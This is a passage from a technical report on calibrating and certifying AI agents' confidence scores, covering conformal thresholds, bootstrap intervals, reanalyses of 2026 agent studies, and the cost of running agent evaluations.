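The distribution of that luck has an exact form. Let $F(s)$ be the share of all future failures with a confidence of at most $s$. If the threshold is $S_{(k)}$, the $k$-th lowest calibration score, its true coverage is $C = F(S_{(k)})$. For independent runs without ties, each value $F(S_i)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, since a random failure is equally likely to sit at any percentile. The coverage is at most $t$ exactly when at least $k$ of these $n$ uniform values are at most $t$, so

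$$P(C \le t) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} t^j (1-t)^{n-j} .$$

This is the distribution function of a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, as before, and its variance is

$$\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)} .$$

The distribution of the scores has dropped out, so the same figures apply to every agent and every confidence score. For a target of 90%:

| Runs | Rank | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% | Coverage exceeded with 95% probability |
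|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.090 | 23% | 0.72 |
| 30 | 28 | 0.052 | 15% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 46 | 0.041 | 11% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 91 | 0.030 | 6% | 0.85 |
| 200 | 181 | 0.021 | 1.5% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.009 | below 0.1% | 0.88 |

Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that coverage can fall well below its average when a threshold is calibrated on 30 runs. One calibration set in seven gives a threshold that covers less than 85% of new cases, and about one in 25 gives a threshold that covers less than 80%.

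Claims of an exact guarantee from a small sample usually refer to the average. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes certifying an AI system from 50 to 100 answers that a person marks right or wrong. Its experiments use single questions, not agent runs. The certified level is the number of right answers divided by one more than the number marked, so 47 right answers out of 50 give 47/51, or 0.92. On average, this formula does not overstate the true success rate, but a 95% lower limit for this system would be 0.85.

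### Choosing the number of runs or a stricter rank

Collecting more runs makes the threshold more dependable. With $n$ runs and a coverage target of $1-\alpha$, the standard deviation of the true coverage is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$. For a 90% target, about 110 runs give a 95% probability that the true coverage exceeds 85%. Exceeding 88% with the same probability takes about 650 runs.

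If more runs are too expensive, the operator can use a higher rank instead. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, developed this for engineering models, where a single region of an aircraft may have few simulated data points. The user sets a minimum coverage $C_{\min}$ and a small probability $\delta$ of falling below it. The method then finds the lowest rank $k$ for which

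$$P\bigl(\mathrm{Beta}(k,\,n+1-k) < C_{\min}\bigr) \le \delta .$$

The equation in the paper sets this probability to $1-\delta$, apparently by mistake. Anyone who implemented it as written would get thresholds that usually miss the minimum.

Even at the highest rank, $k = n$, coverage falls below $C_{\min}$ with probability $C_{\min}^{\,n}$, so the method needs $n \ge \ln\delta / \ln C_{\min}$ to keep that probability at or below $\delta$.

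| Coverage | Runs for the average guarantee | Runs for 95% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 98% | 49 | 149 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

Greater certainty requires a more cautious threshold. In the paper's setting, the threshold is the half-width of an interval around a prediction, so a higher rank means wider intervals. The table below compares the ranks for 90% coverage. The last column gives the approximate widening if prediction errors are normally distributed.

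| Runs | Usual rank | Rank for 95% certainty | Average coverage at the stricter rank | Wider by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28 | 30 | 0.97 | 29% |
| 50 | 46 | 49 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 100 | 91 | 96 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 200 | 181 | 188 | 0.94 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 916 | 0.92 | 5% |

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues suggest lowering the minimum or the certainty if the intervals become too wide to use. Their method matters most when users want a separate threshold for each kind of case. An operator with 300 failed runs split evenly among six kinds of task has only 50 for each threshold.

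*Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the same correction and adds a version for the next $m$ cases, because an operator checking a threshold sees only finitely many. If the threshold comes from 100 failures and the operator counts how many of the next 50 it catches, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the true coverage. Catching 42 of 50 therefore doesn't prove that a threshold set for 90% is broken.

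### Turning a run into one score

Coverage on single steps, like calibration, does not carry over to whole runs. If each step is covered 95% of the time, all ten steps of a run are covered about 60% of the time when misses are independent. That figure could fall to 50% if no run has more than one miss. *AEGIS* (2026), which calibrates a robot's alarm step by step, states that its method gives no clean guarantee for a whole trajectory because the steps are correlated. Lin and colleagues add that an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, so later steps may not resemble those used for calibration.

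Researchers in robot planning avoid the problem by scoring each run by its worst step. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) describes the method for a language model that plans a robot's moves in a simulated grid world. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each of six actions, such as turning left or picking up an object. For each calibration mission, which must have a known correct plan, the researchers find the step at which the model gave the correct action its lowest probability, and record one minus that probability as the mission's score. The usual rank rule then gives a cut-off $\hat q$.

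On a new mission, the planner lists every action with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If only one action qualifies, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the list. If the worst step of a mission passes the cut-off, every other step does too, so a target of 95% applies to the whole plan. Each mission gives one calibration score, however many steps it has.

This also handles dependence on earlier decisions. The calibration prompts describe missions where every earlier action was correct. On a new mission, the history stays correct as long as every list so far contained the right action and the person picked it. But the method needs a fixed menu of actions and a known right answer at each step, which an agent that writes free text or code doesn't have. Such an agent needs another way to reduce a run to one number, such as the lowest confidence the agent stated during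 it.

Wang and colleagues used 400 missions for calibration and another 400 for testing. With a target of 95%, their fine-tuned planner completed 98.7% of the test missions correctly, with human help when it requested it. The Beta distribution for 400 runs has a standard deviation of only 0.011, so a lucky calibration set probably doesn't explain the excess. With a target of 85%, the planner still completed 97% correctly. The high rates may be partly because the test counts any correct plan, and a mission may have several besides the one used for calibration.

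In their results, raising the target from 90% to 95% increased the share of steps at which the planner asked for help from 4.4% to 9.7% and reduced the share of missions completed without help from 70% to 50%. With 100 calibration runs, moving to the stricter rank in the table above also raises average coverage from about 90% to about 95%.

An operator can count requests for help but can't observe coverage directly, because that requires knowing the correct action at every step. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) warns that the help rate and the coverage rate generally differ. A planner that rarely asks for help may be accurate or confidently wrong.

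### Which runs count towards n

If a guarantee concerns only failures, only failed runs count toward calibrating it. The review rule described earlier needs at least 9 failures, or 29 for 95% certainty. An agent that fails 30% of the time produces 9 failures in about 30 runs and 29 in about 100. An agent that fails 3.5% of the time, like Kimi-K2.5 on telecom tasks, needs about 260 runs to produce 9 failures and about 830 to produce 29.

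Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) face this limit in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* when they try to locate the decisive error in a failed run. Their method returns a block of consecutive steps that should contain the error with a chosen probability, so the agents can return to the start of the block and retry. The only academic dataset in which people had marked the decisive step held 184 failed runs, too few to also fine-tune a scoring model. They used half for calibration and half for testing. With 92 calibration runs and a target of 80%, the true coverage has a standard deviation of 0.041.

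The blocks were also long. At 80% coverage, the best method on this dataset excluded only 31% of the steps, because the scoring models could barely distinguish the decisive step from the others. More calibration runs would have made the coverage more predictable but not shortened the blocks much.

Other guarantees apply only to successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) limits how often a robot's failure alarm interrupts a run that was going well, so it calibrates on successful runs. It splits these into two groups, one to learn how scores normally develop during a run and one to set the width of the alarm band. This suits strong agents, which succeed often, but leaves little data for weak ones.

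### When runs share tasks

The Beta distribution assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one task are not independent. Ramos and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which all $m$ runs of a task have the same score. The $k$-th lowest of the $n$ scores is then the $\lceil k/m \rceil$-th lowest of the $b$ task scores, so coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\lceil k/m \rceil$ and $b+1-\lceil k/m \rceil$.

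Suppose an operator runs 50 tasks four times each and sets a threshold for 90% coverage. If all four runs of each task gave the same score, the threshold at rank 181 among the 200 runs would be the score at rank 46 among the 50 tasks. It would be exactly as reliable as a threshold from 50 independent runs, so the standard deviation of its coverage would be 0.041, compared with 0.021 for 200 independent runs. Real repeats vary, so the true standard deviation lies between these values, depending on the intraclass correlation of the scores.

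Calibrating on runs that share tasks can even break the average guarantee. With 25 tasks and four identical runs of each, rank 91 among the 100 runs is rank 23 among the 25 tasks, so average coverage on new tasks is 23/26, or 88%. With five tasks and 20 identical runs of each, it is 83%, because a 90% threshold needs at least nine tasks. Keeping one randomly chosen run per task restores the guarantee, with $n$ equal to the number of tasks.

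Runs can also depend on earlier runs, for example if an agent saves notes that later runs read. Ramos and colleagues model a series in which each score partly carries over from the one before, and set a 90% threshold from 50 scores. Coverage of the next score varies more widely as the carry-over gets stronger, and is more often close to 100% and more often below 85%.

### When the agent changes

A new model version or a new tool can shift the scores after the threshold is set. Ramos and colleagues show that such a shift changes each level of coverage to a different one but doesn't affect the randomness that comes from sampling the calibration data. In their example, the scores are the absolute values of normally distributed errors, and the threshold is meant to cover 90% of them. If new errors are 10% larger, average coverage falls by about three percentage points. By the same formula, errors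 50% larger would reduce it to about 73%.

Extra calibration runs from the old agent can't fix this. With 1,000 of them, coverage would still be centred on the wrong value, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The operator needs labelled runs of the new agent or a way to reweight the old ones.

Some thresholds still meet their target after the environment changes. Wang and colleagues kept their old threshold and tested their planner on 80 missions with a different grid and different objects. It completed 98.1% of them correctly, above the 95% target. A version trained without their method fell from 98.7% to 95.1%, only 0.1 percentage points above the target. With 80 missions, the standard error is about two percentage points.

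### A threshold for stopping doomed runs

Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, use thresholds to cut computing costs. Their system predicts failure from the language model's internal activations and stops a run if the predicted risk is too high at any of the first six rounds. The guarantee is on recall, the share of runs that would eventually succeed that pass all six checks. Limiting how many of these runs each check stops doesn't determine recall, because recall also depends on whether the checks stop the same runs. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs together pass 98% if they stop the same runs and 96% if they stop different ones.

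For each check, Ruan and colleagues use the same Beta calculation as the stricter ranks above to choose a threshold whose recall meets a set level with 95% certainty. They report that the ordinary conformal rank saves more computation but can miss its target when the calibration set is small. On separate runs, they then try 46,656 combinations of levels for the six checks and keep the one that saves the most computation while exceeding the overall target by at least 0.02. The margin is there because the best of so many combinations probably did well partly by luck.

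They tested three small language models in two environments, a crafting game and the simulated store WebShop, with 800 runs for each pairing of model and environment. In the crafting game, each model attempted 100 tasks eight times each. They used 20 tasks, or 160 runs, to set the thresholds, another 20 to choose the combination, and 60 to test it. For every model and environment, average recall across 20 random splits was within 0.024 of each target. For the best model in the crafting game, the method cut the generated text by 60% at a recall of 90%, and by 45% at a recall of 95%.

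Results vary considerably between splits. The average saving of 45% has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so an operator with one calibration set could save far more or far less.

Ruan and colleagues recommend testing the finished system once on fresh runs to get a formal guarantee. They calculate that 114 successful runs can support a recall target of at most 0.974, even if the system stops none of them. This calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the 114 successes came from 20 tasks, and repeats of a task always gave the same result, the highest target would be $0.05^{1/20}$, or 0.86.

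The method stops fewer runs when successes are scarce, because a check stops none if it has too few successful runs to support its level. On simulated household tasks, the weakest model rarely succeeded, and the savings shrank to between 1% and 4%. With a stronger model on the same tasks, the method saved 10.7%, and average recall was 0.943 against a target of 0.95.

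## Bootstrap intervals, and what they show in published agent studies

Ruan and colleagues judged how much their results depended on luck by splitting the same runs at random 20 times. The bootstrap, a more general method, draws new samples from the existing runs, with replacement, and recomputes the result on each one. The spread of these results estimates how much the result would vary between studies. The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error, which suits agent data, where tasks repeat, steps share outcomes, and researchers often fit and test a calibrator on the same runs.

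### The procedure for agent runs

For a study with $T$ tasks, a 95% interval takes four steps:

1. Draw $T$ tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Include every run of each drawn task, with all its steps.
2. Refit every calibrator on the drawn runs. Repeat any other choice that used the outcomes, such as picking the best of several scores.
3. Compute the measure. To compare two scores, compute both on the same drawn runs and subtract.
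4. Repeat the first three steps 2,000 times, sort the results, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

If each task has only one run, resampling tasks is the same as resampling runs. Resampling single steps makes the interval too narrow because the steps of a run share one outcome, and the error grows as runs get longer. On question-answering runs that averaged 3.2 steps, Lin and colleagues got half-widths of 0.032 by resampling whole runs and 0.027 by resampling steps.

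Fitting on different runs would produce a different calibrator, and a bootstrap interval includes this variation only if researchers refit the calibrator on each resample instead of resampling its finished predictions. They don't need to refit when they test a finished calibrator on separate runs, but the interval then applies only to that calibrator, not to the method of fitting it.

Refitting the calibrator on each bootstrap sample can also leak test outcomes into the fitting data. A sample of 300 draws from 300 runs contains about 190 different runs (63%), and the other draws are copies. If one copy of a run lands in the half used for fitting and another in the half used for testing, the calibrator is tested on an outcome it was fitted to. All copies of a run must therefore go into the same half, and so must all runs of a task.

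When two agents run the same tasks, the interval for their paired difference can exclude zero even if their separate intervals overlap. Hathidara trained an agent to predict its own success, which raised the AUROC of its early confidence scores from 0.689 (interval 0.640 to 0.733) to 0.761 (0.716 to 0.798). Those intervals overlap, but the paired difference on the same tasks was 0.072, with an interval of 0.026 to 0.112, which excludes zero.

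The number of bootstrap repetitions matters when an interval ends close to zero. In a side experiment on 150 chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.089 between errors on different questions. The lower end of its interval varied from 0.016 to 0.023 depending on the random seed.

Drawing more bootstrap samples can't make up for having few failures. If an agent fails four of 114 runs, as Kimi-K2.5 did on telecom tasks, about 1.7% of bootstrap samples contain no failures, so their AUROC is undefined. The rest draw all their failures from the same four runs. If every success outranks all four failures, the AUROC is 1 in every sample where it is defined, and the interval has zero width.

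### Why the percentile interval fails for ECE

The percentile interval assumes that resampled values scatter around the estimate the way the estimate scatters around the true value. This is roughly correct for the signed gap and the Brier score, which are simple averages, but wrong for ECE, because resampling adds more upward bias to an estimate that is already biased upward.

Take the calibrated agent from earlier, with 100 runs, ten equally filled bins and success rates near one half. The observed gap in each bin has a standard deviation of $s = 0.16$, and this noise alone gives an average ECE of 0.13. Resampling adds fresh noise of the same size to each observed gap. The two variances add up, so the average ECE of the bootstrap samples is

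$$0.8\,\sqrt{s^2+s^2} = 0.8 \times 1.41\,s \approx 0.18 .$$

The bootstrap values have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a typical 95% interval runs from 0.10 to 0.25 and excludes the true value, zero. Collecting more runs doesn't help, because the noise and the interval shrink at the same rate. With 10,000 runs, the interval would be about 0.010 to 0.025 and would still exclude zero.

The additional bias from resampling nearly disappears for a badly miscalibrated agent. If every bin has a true gap of 0.32, noise rarely reverses a gap's sign, and the bootstrap average is 0.33. The percentile interval is therefore least reliable for well-calibrated agents, which are the ones researchers most want to certify.

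Several variants try to correct the bias:

- **Basic interval.** It reflects the percentiles around the estimate. The lower end is twice the estimate minus the 97.5th percentile, and the upper end is twice the estimate minus the 2.5th.
- **Bias-corrected percentiles.** This method counts how many bootstrap values lie below the estimate, here about 8% instead of half, and shifts both percentiles to compensate. The upper end moves to the 21st percentile and the lower end to roughly the lowest value in a million. With 2,000 repetitions, the software can only return the smallest value it has.
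- **Test inversion.** For each possible error $d$, the researcher simulates agents whose scores are wrong by $d$ everywhere. The interval contains every $d$ for which the measured ECE falls within the middle 95% of simulated values.

The table applies the normal approximation to the same calibrated agent, for a study that measures an ECE of 0.13.

| Method | 95% interval | How often such intervals contain the true value, zero |
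|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 0.10 to 0.25 | Never |
| Bias-corrected percentile | 0.05 to 0.15 | Never |
| Basic | 0.00 to 0.15 | About half the time |
| Test inversion | 0.00 to 0.19 | 95% |

Test inversion works here because it simulates the bias instead of trying to subtract it. Its weakness is that it assumes all scores are wrong by the same amount. Simulations by Sun and colleagues showed the same failure of bootstrap intervals for squared calibration error. The figures in the table were calculated, not tested on agent runs, so it is worth checking the coverage by simulation with a study's own scores.

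A published estimate near the bottom of its own interval is a sign of the problem. Hathidara reports an ECE of 0.051 for one trained agent's early steps, with an interval of 0.041 to 0.084, which extends about three times as far above the estimate as below it. The pattern is milder in larger samples with larger errors. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.097, with an interval of 0.075 to 0.126, for a language model tested on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Training the model to agree with wrong answers raised the ECE by 0.006, but a permutation test of this difference gave a p-value of 0.38, so even 1,000 questions were too few to distinguish it from chance.

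### 300 question-answering runs

Lin and colleagues made the most careful use of the bootstrap on agent runs. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-32B, attempted 300 questions from HotpotQA, with a limit of six steps per question. At each step it either searched for a page or gave its final answer, and it stated the probability that the final answer would be correct. The agent answered 197 questions correctly and failed 103. The runs contained 954 scored steps in total, and 201 runs took exactly three steps.

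The researchers compared the stated probability with three other scores. The first was the same probability after isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases. The second was the product of the agent's confidences in its individual steps so far. The third was a baseline that predicted success from the step number alone.

| Score | ECE over all steps | Interval without refitting | Interval with refitting | AUROC |
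|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.125 | 0.102 to 0.165 | 0.102 to 0.165 | 0.591 |
| Recalibrated probability | 0.028 | 0.018 to 0.076 | 0.017 to 0.133 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.060 to 0.132 | 0.059 to 0.130 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.083 | 0.025 to 0.127 | 0.562 |

Refitting doubled the width of the interval for the recalibrated probability, which now overlaps the interval for the original score. Without refitting, it lies entirely below that interval, so recalibration appears to have clearly reduced the ECE. All the intervals are longer on the upper side, and Lin and colleagues state that they didn't correct the intervals for bias, so the lower end of 0.017 isn't evidence that the recalibrated score is still miscalibrated.

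They also looked for steps where the calibration was especially poor. For each score, they computed the ECE separately at every step number with at least 30 runs, and divided the largest value by the ECE over all steps. The largest of several noisy, positive numbers is usually high by chance, so they simulated a score that was calibrated at every step, with the same number of runs and the same bins. Its ratio had a median of 2.2, and 95% of the values fell between 1.1 and 5.0. The stated probability had a ratio of 2.3, close to the simulated median. Of the five scores they tested (the fifth used the total length of the run, which nobody knows while it is in progress), only the recalibrated probability had a ratio above the simulated range, at 9.3.

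That ratio is high mainly because recalibration corrected little beyond the average. It reduced the ECE over all steps by 78%, but the ECE at the worst step by only 10%, from 0.289 to 0.260.

| Step | Signed gap | Signed gap after recalibration | Success rate | Mean stated probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.166 | −0.072 | 0.657 | 0.490 | 300 |
| 2 | −0.025 | −0.027 | 0.659 | 0.634 | 299 |
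| 3 | +0.163 | +0.014 | 0.680 | 0.842 | 256 |
| 4 | +0.278 | +0.263 | 0.345 | 0.624 | 55 |
| 5 | +0.283 | +0.316 | 0.276 | 0.559 | 29 |
| 6 | +0.320 | +0.414 | 0.133 | 0.453 | 15 |

A score near 0.5 usually came from the first step of a run, and about two thirds of runs succeeded, so the fitted curve raised such scores. At the sixth step, a score near 0.5 came from a run that was going badly, and raising it made the overconfidence worse.

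Only two of the 15 runs that reached the sixth step succeeded. The group is small, but a calibrated agent with an average confidence of 0.453 would have two or fewer successes only about 1% of the time. Combining steps gives firmer evidence. The gap was −0.096 over the first two steps and +0.286 over the last three. The difference of 0.381 has an interval of 0.248 to 0.505 and was positive in all 5,000 bootstrap samples. Easy questions were finished by the fourth step, so the remaining runs were mostly failures, and the agent lowered its estimates too little to reflect this. The larger gap in later steps therefore doesn't mean that the agent became more overconfident over the course of each run.

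Other comparisons were less conclusive. Lin and colleagues computed twelve paired differences between the step-number baseline and the other scores, and five of the intervals excluded zero. Testing this many differences produces false alarms, so they applied the Holm adjustment, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Two differences remained significant. One was for the score that used the total length of the run. The other was for the product of step confidences, which ranked runs better than the step number did, by 0.085 in AUROC (0.031 to 0.155).

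Refitting the baseline on each bootstrap sample can bias such comparisons against it. The stated probability's AUROC was 0.029 higher than the baseline's, but the average difference over the bootstrap samples was 0.045. Each sample has only about 190 different runs on which to fit the baseline, while the stated probability needs no fitting. This disadvantage may be why the interval for the difference, 0.002 to 0.112, just excludes zero before the Holm adjustment.

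### The drift in other agents

Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions, and with two smaller models on the simulated household tasks, which had a limit of 50 steps. In these tasks, "early" refers to the first ten step numbers and "late" to the last ten.

| Agent and task | Runs | Early signed gap | Late signed gap | Difference, with interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
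| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 300 | −0.096 | +0.286 | 0.381 (0.248 to 0.505) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 300 | +0.245 | +0.608 | 0.363 (0.084 to 0.597) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 512 | −0.117 | +0.420 | 0.536 (0.456 to 0.619) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 416 | +0.301 | +0.832 | 0.530 (0.463 to 0.600) |

All four agents became more overconfident at late steps, although the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 steps. At early steps, two were underconfident and two were overconfident, so no single correction for those steps would suit them all. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen2.5-32B (72% against 66%), but its ECE was twice as high, at 0.248.

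The usefulness of the stated probability also depended on the task. On the household tasks, it ranked runs far worse than the step number, by 0.219 for Qwen3.5-9B (0.174 to 0.271) and by 0.469 for Llama. 134 games are easily enough to detect differences this large. With Gemini on HotpotQA, the stated probability ranked runs better than the step number, and that difference also remained significant after the Holm adjustment.

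Lin and colleagues also used the 300 question-answering runs to measure how many labels a simple calibrator needs. They fitted the isotonic curve and the step-number baseline on random subsets and tested them on other runs, 400 times for each subset size. Both had a lower ECE than the raw stated probability in about three quarters of the splits with 25 labelled runs, and in almost all of them with 200. More labels did not improve the ranking ability of either. An agent with an error below 0.125 would need more runs before recalibration reliably helped.

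### Three more studies from 2026

The next table compares these samples with those of two studies introduced earlier and a new one, *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). *TRACER* proposes a score that combines unlikely wording, repetition and mismatches between an agent's actions and the tool results. The score gives most weight to the worst steps of a run.

| Study | Tasks | Runs with the rarer outcome | Unit of resampling | What the sample can resolve |
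|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, questions (Qwen2.5-32B) | 300 | 103 | Run, with refitting | Late overconfidence, but few differences between scores |
| Lin and colleagues, household | 134 games | 249 (Qwen), 132 (Llama) | Game, with refitting | Late overconfidence and large differences between scores |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | 50 to 200 per set | 10 to 98 | Task | Some scores against chance, but few against each other |
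| Hathidara, live household agent | 128 | About 20% of attempts | Task | Better early ranking across tasks, but not within a task |
| Tayebati and colleagues | 50 to 115 per set | Not tabulated | No intervals | Probably the largest gains only |

Bouchard and Chauhan tested 22 scores on each of 20 combinations of model and task set. In eight combinations, fewer than 20 runs had the rarer outcome, and the median half-width of the AUROC intervals there was 0.17. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the best score had an interval entirely above 0.5, but the researchers picked the best scores after seeing the results, which weakens this evidence. If all 22 scores were useless and independent, at least one would have an interval entirely above 0.5 in about 43% of combinations, or roughly nine of the 20. Eighteen is well above that, so the scores as a whole contain real information, but it is doubtful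 that the best score in any one combination is really better than the others.

Of their 240 AUROC values for scores based on word probabilities, 91 were below 0.5, which would mean that higher confidence went with failure. Only 21 of these had intervals entirely below 0.5. Chance alone would produce about six such intervals, so the reversal is probably real in some combinations but not in most of the 91.

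Bouchard and Chauhan mainly conclude that agreement among repeated runs is often the best kind of score. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, by between 0.08 and 0.44. The paired interval excludes zero only for Qwen3.5-9B, where the difference is 0.438 (0.244 to 0.614). The comparison also gives agreement an advantage, because they chose the best of six agreement scores but the best of only two self-assessments. They kept these choices fixed in every bootstrap sample instead of choosing again, so the intervals leave out the luck involved in choosing.

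Hathidara tested four versions of the training reward, and all four improved the early AUROC, by 0.048 to 0.101, with intervals above zero. The ECE over all steps fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. The sample is easily large enough to detect that change, but much of it came from a drop in the agent's average confidence. That average fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful runs.

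An operator who wants to stop a failing attempt and start again needs a score that separates good and bad attempts at the same task. Only tasks with both successful and failed attempts can test this, and the comparisons between trained and untrained agents had just seven to 13 of them. None of the early differences was distinguishable from zero. Bootstrap intervals are also too narrow with so few tasks. If the differences between tasks follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval contains the true value about 88% of the time with seven tasks and about 92% with 13. Hathidara reports about 100 paired differences, so about five of their intervals would exclude zero by chance even if training had no effect.

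Resampling tasks also leaves out the randomness of training, and each version of the live agent was trained only once. In separate experiments on recorded WebShop runs, Hathidara trained two methods twice each, and the AUROC differed between repeats by 0.06 for one method and 0.08 for the other. These differences are about as large as the live agent's gains. The intervals for the recorded runs came from resampling individual steps. For WebShop, they use only 18 to 23 successful steps, which probably come from even fewer successful runs.

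Tayebati and colleagues tested three models on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Their score had a higher AUROC than the best of four existing scores in all nine combinations of model and task type, by 0.04 to 0.20. Their results tables don't include intervals, but the formulas for comparing two AUROCs give a rough estimate of the precision. With a 30% failure rate and a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the difference has a standard error of about 0.05 for 114 tasks and 0.075 for 50. Four of the nine gains would then exceed 1.96 standard errors. After a Holm adjustment, only the gain of 0.174 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on retail tasks would clearly remain significant.

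The nine gains are all in the same direction, which is stronger evidence than any single gain. But they come from only three sets of tasks, so they are not independent. Tayebati and colleagues also conclude that taking the strongest warning signal at each step works better than adding or multiplying the signals. In seven of the nine combinations, its lead over the next best method was 0.014 or less. Even if the AUROC estimates had a correlation of 0.9, none of the nine leads would reach 1.96 standard errors.

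### What recorded runs can and cannot show

Anyone with the recordings of finished runs can recompute the intervals, change the bins, fit a new calibrator or test a score that needs only the stored text. These checks cost little, and their results are sometimes disappointing. Bouchard and Chauhan found that counting the agent's turns, and treating fewer turns as a sign of success, gave an AUROC of 0.78 for MiniMax-M3 on the airline tasks. Their best agreement score, which required three extra runs of every task, reached 0.74. The data included only 13 failures, too few to prove that counting turns is better, but the result shows that a new score should be compared with run length.

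Resampling adds no information beyond what the original runs contain. A bootstrap of 50 airline tasks estimates how the result would vary with another 50 tasks of the same kind, but not how the agent would handle hotel bookings or a new search tool. It also repeats any errors in the labels. Lin and colleagues lost 96 household runs when the planning program hung, and resampling the remaining runs could not show whether the lost ones would have failed more often.

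Recordings of uninterrupted runs also cannot show whether acting on a score would help. A monitor that stops an agent at the third step, or asks the customer a question, changes what happens next, and the recording contains only what happened without that intervention. Scores based on agreement need several runs of each task, so Lin and colleagues could not test them on their 300 question-answering runs.

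## What runs cost, and how to divide a budget between tasks and repeats

New runs can answer questions that recordings can't, but they cost money and time. A study that runs $n$ tasks $T$ times each costs

$$C = nT\,(c + \ell + q) ,$$

where $c$ is the price of one run, $\ell$ is the price of finding out whether it succeeded, and $q$ is the price of any extra sampling that the confidence method needs. The cost depends only on the total number of runs, $nT$, but the study's precision also depends on how many different tasks those runs cover.

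### Current prices

Most of the tokens (word fragments) that a run uses are input, because the software sends the model the whole conversation again at every step. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, about 97% of tokens were input. Five runs on each of 40 tasks used 10.2 million tokens in total, or about 51,000 per run. Those 200 runs cost \$0.78 to \$2.98 on models with downloadable weights, and would cost \$12 to \$57 at the list prices of three Claude models.

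Coding runs are longer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) used 25.58 billion tokens for 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, or about 426,000 per run. That is more than any of its three models could read at once, so the total must count the conversation again at each step. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at \$8 per million input tokens, \$40 per million output tokens, and \$0.40 per million cached input tokens, which are tokens the provider has recently processed and stored. If 97% of the tokens are input, a run of 426,000 tokens would cost \$3.82 without caching, or about \$1 with 90% of the input cached.

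Actual bills are in the same range. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected costs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. The leaderboard cost about \$40,000, with each configuration running each task only once. The median on SWE-bench Verified was \$3.26 per run, but individual configurations ranged from \$0.08 to \$32. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports several hundred dollars for running each of the 500 tasks once, which is closer to \$1 per run.

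Some runs cost far more. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), tested whether models could break into a simulated company network without help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was \$168 per run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that all 12 attempts succeeded and that the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. At the median cost, 12 runs come to about \$2,000. From 12 successes in 12 runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 0.78, and we can't compute an AUROC without at least one failure.

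Some of the cheapest runs were in *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025), where short analyses of biological data cost \$0.02 to \$0.19 per run. The last column of the table below gives the price of 157 runs, enough to detect a signed gap of 0.10 if the runs are independent.

| Tasks | Cost per run | 157 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Construction finance, downloadable models | \$0.004–0.015 | \$0.60–2.30 |
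| Biological data analysis | \$0.02–0.19 | \$3–30 |
| Airline customer service, median | \$0.44 | \$69 |
| General assistant questions (GAIA), median | \$0.85 | \$133 |
| SWE-bench Verified, median | \$3.26 | \$512 |
| Hard cyber range, median | \$168 | \$26,400 |

Tokens aren't always the largest cost. *ResearchGym* (2026), which has agents carry out machine-learning research, estimates just over \$300 for model calls and another \$360 for the graphics processor the agents use to run their experiments.

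Labels cost almost nothing when a program checks the result. The closest published price for having another model read the run is about \$0.60 per task, which *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports for Claude Opus 4.7 checking benchmark tasks for errors. If judging a finished run costs the same, the label costs more than a typical airline run. A person who takes ten minutes per label at \$30 an hour costs \$5 per label, which is eleven times the price of the airline run but 3% of the price of the cyber run.

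### Ten passes over the same 500 tasks

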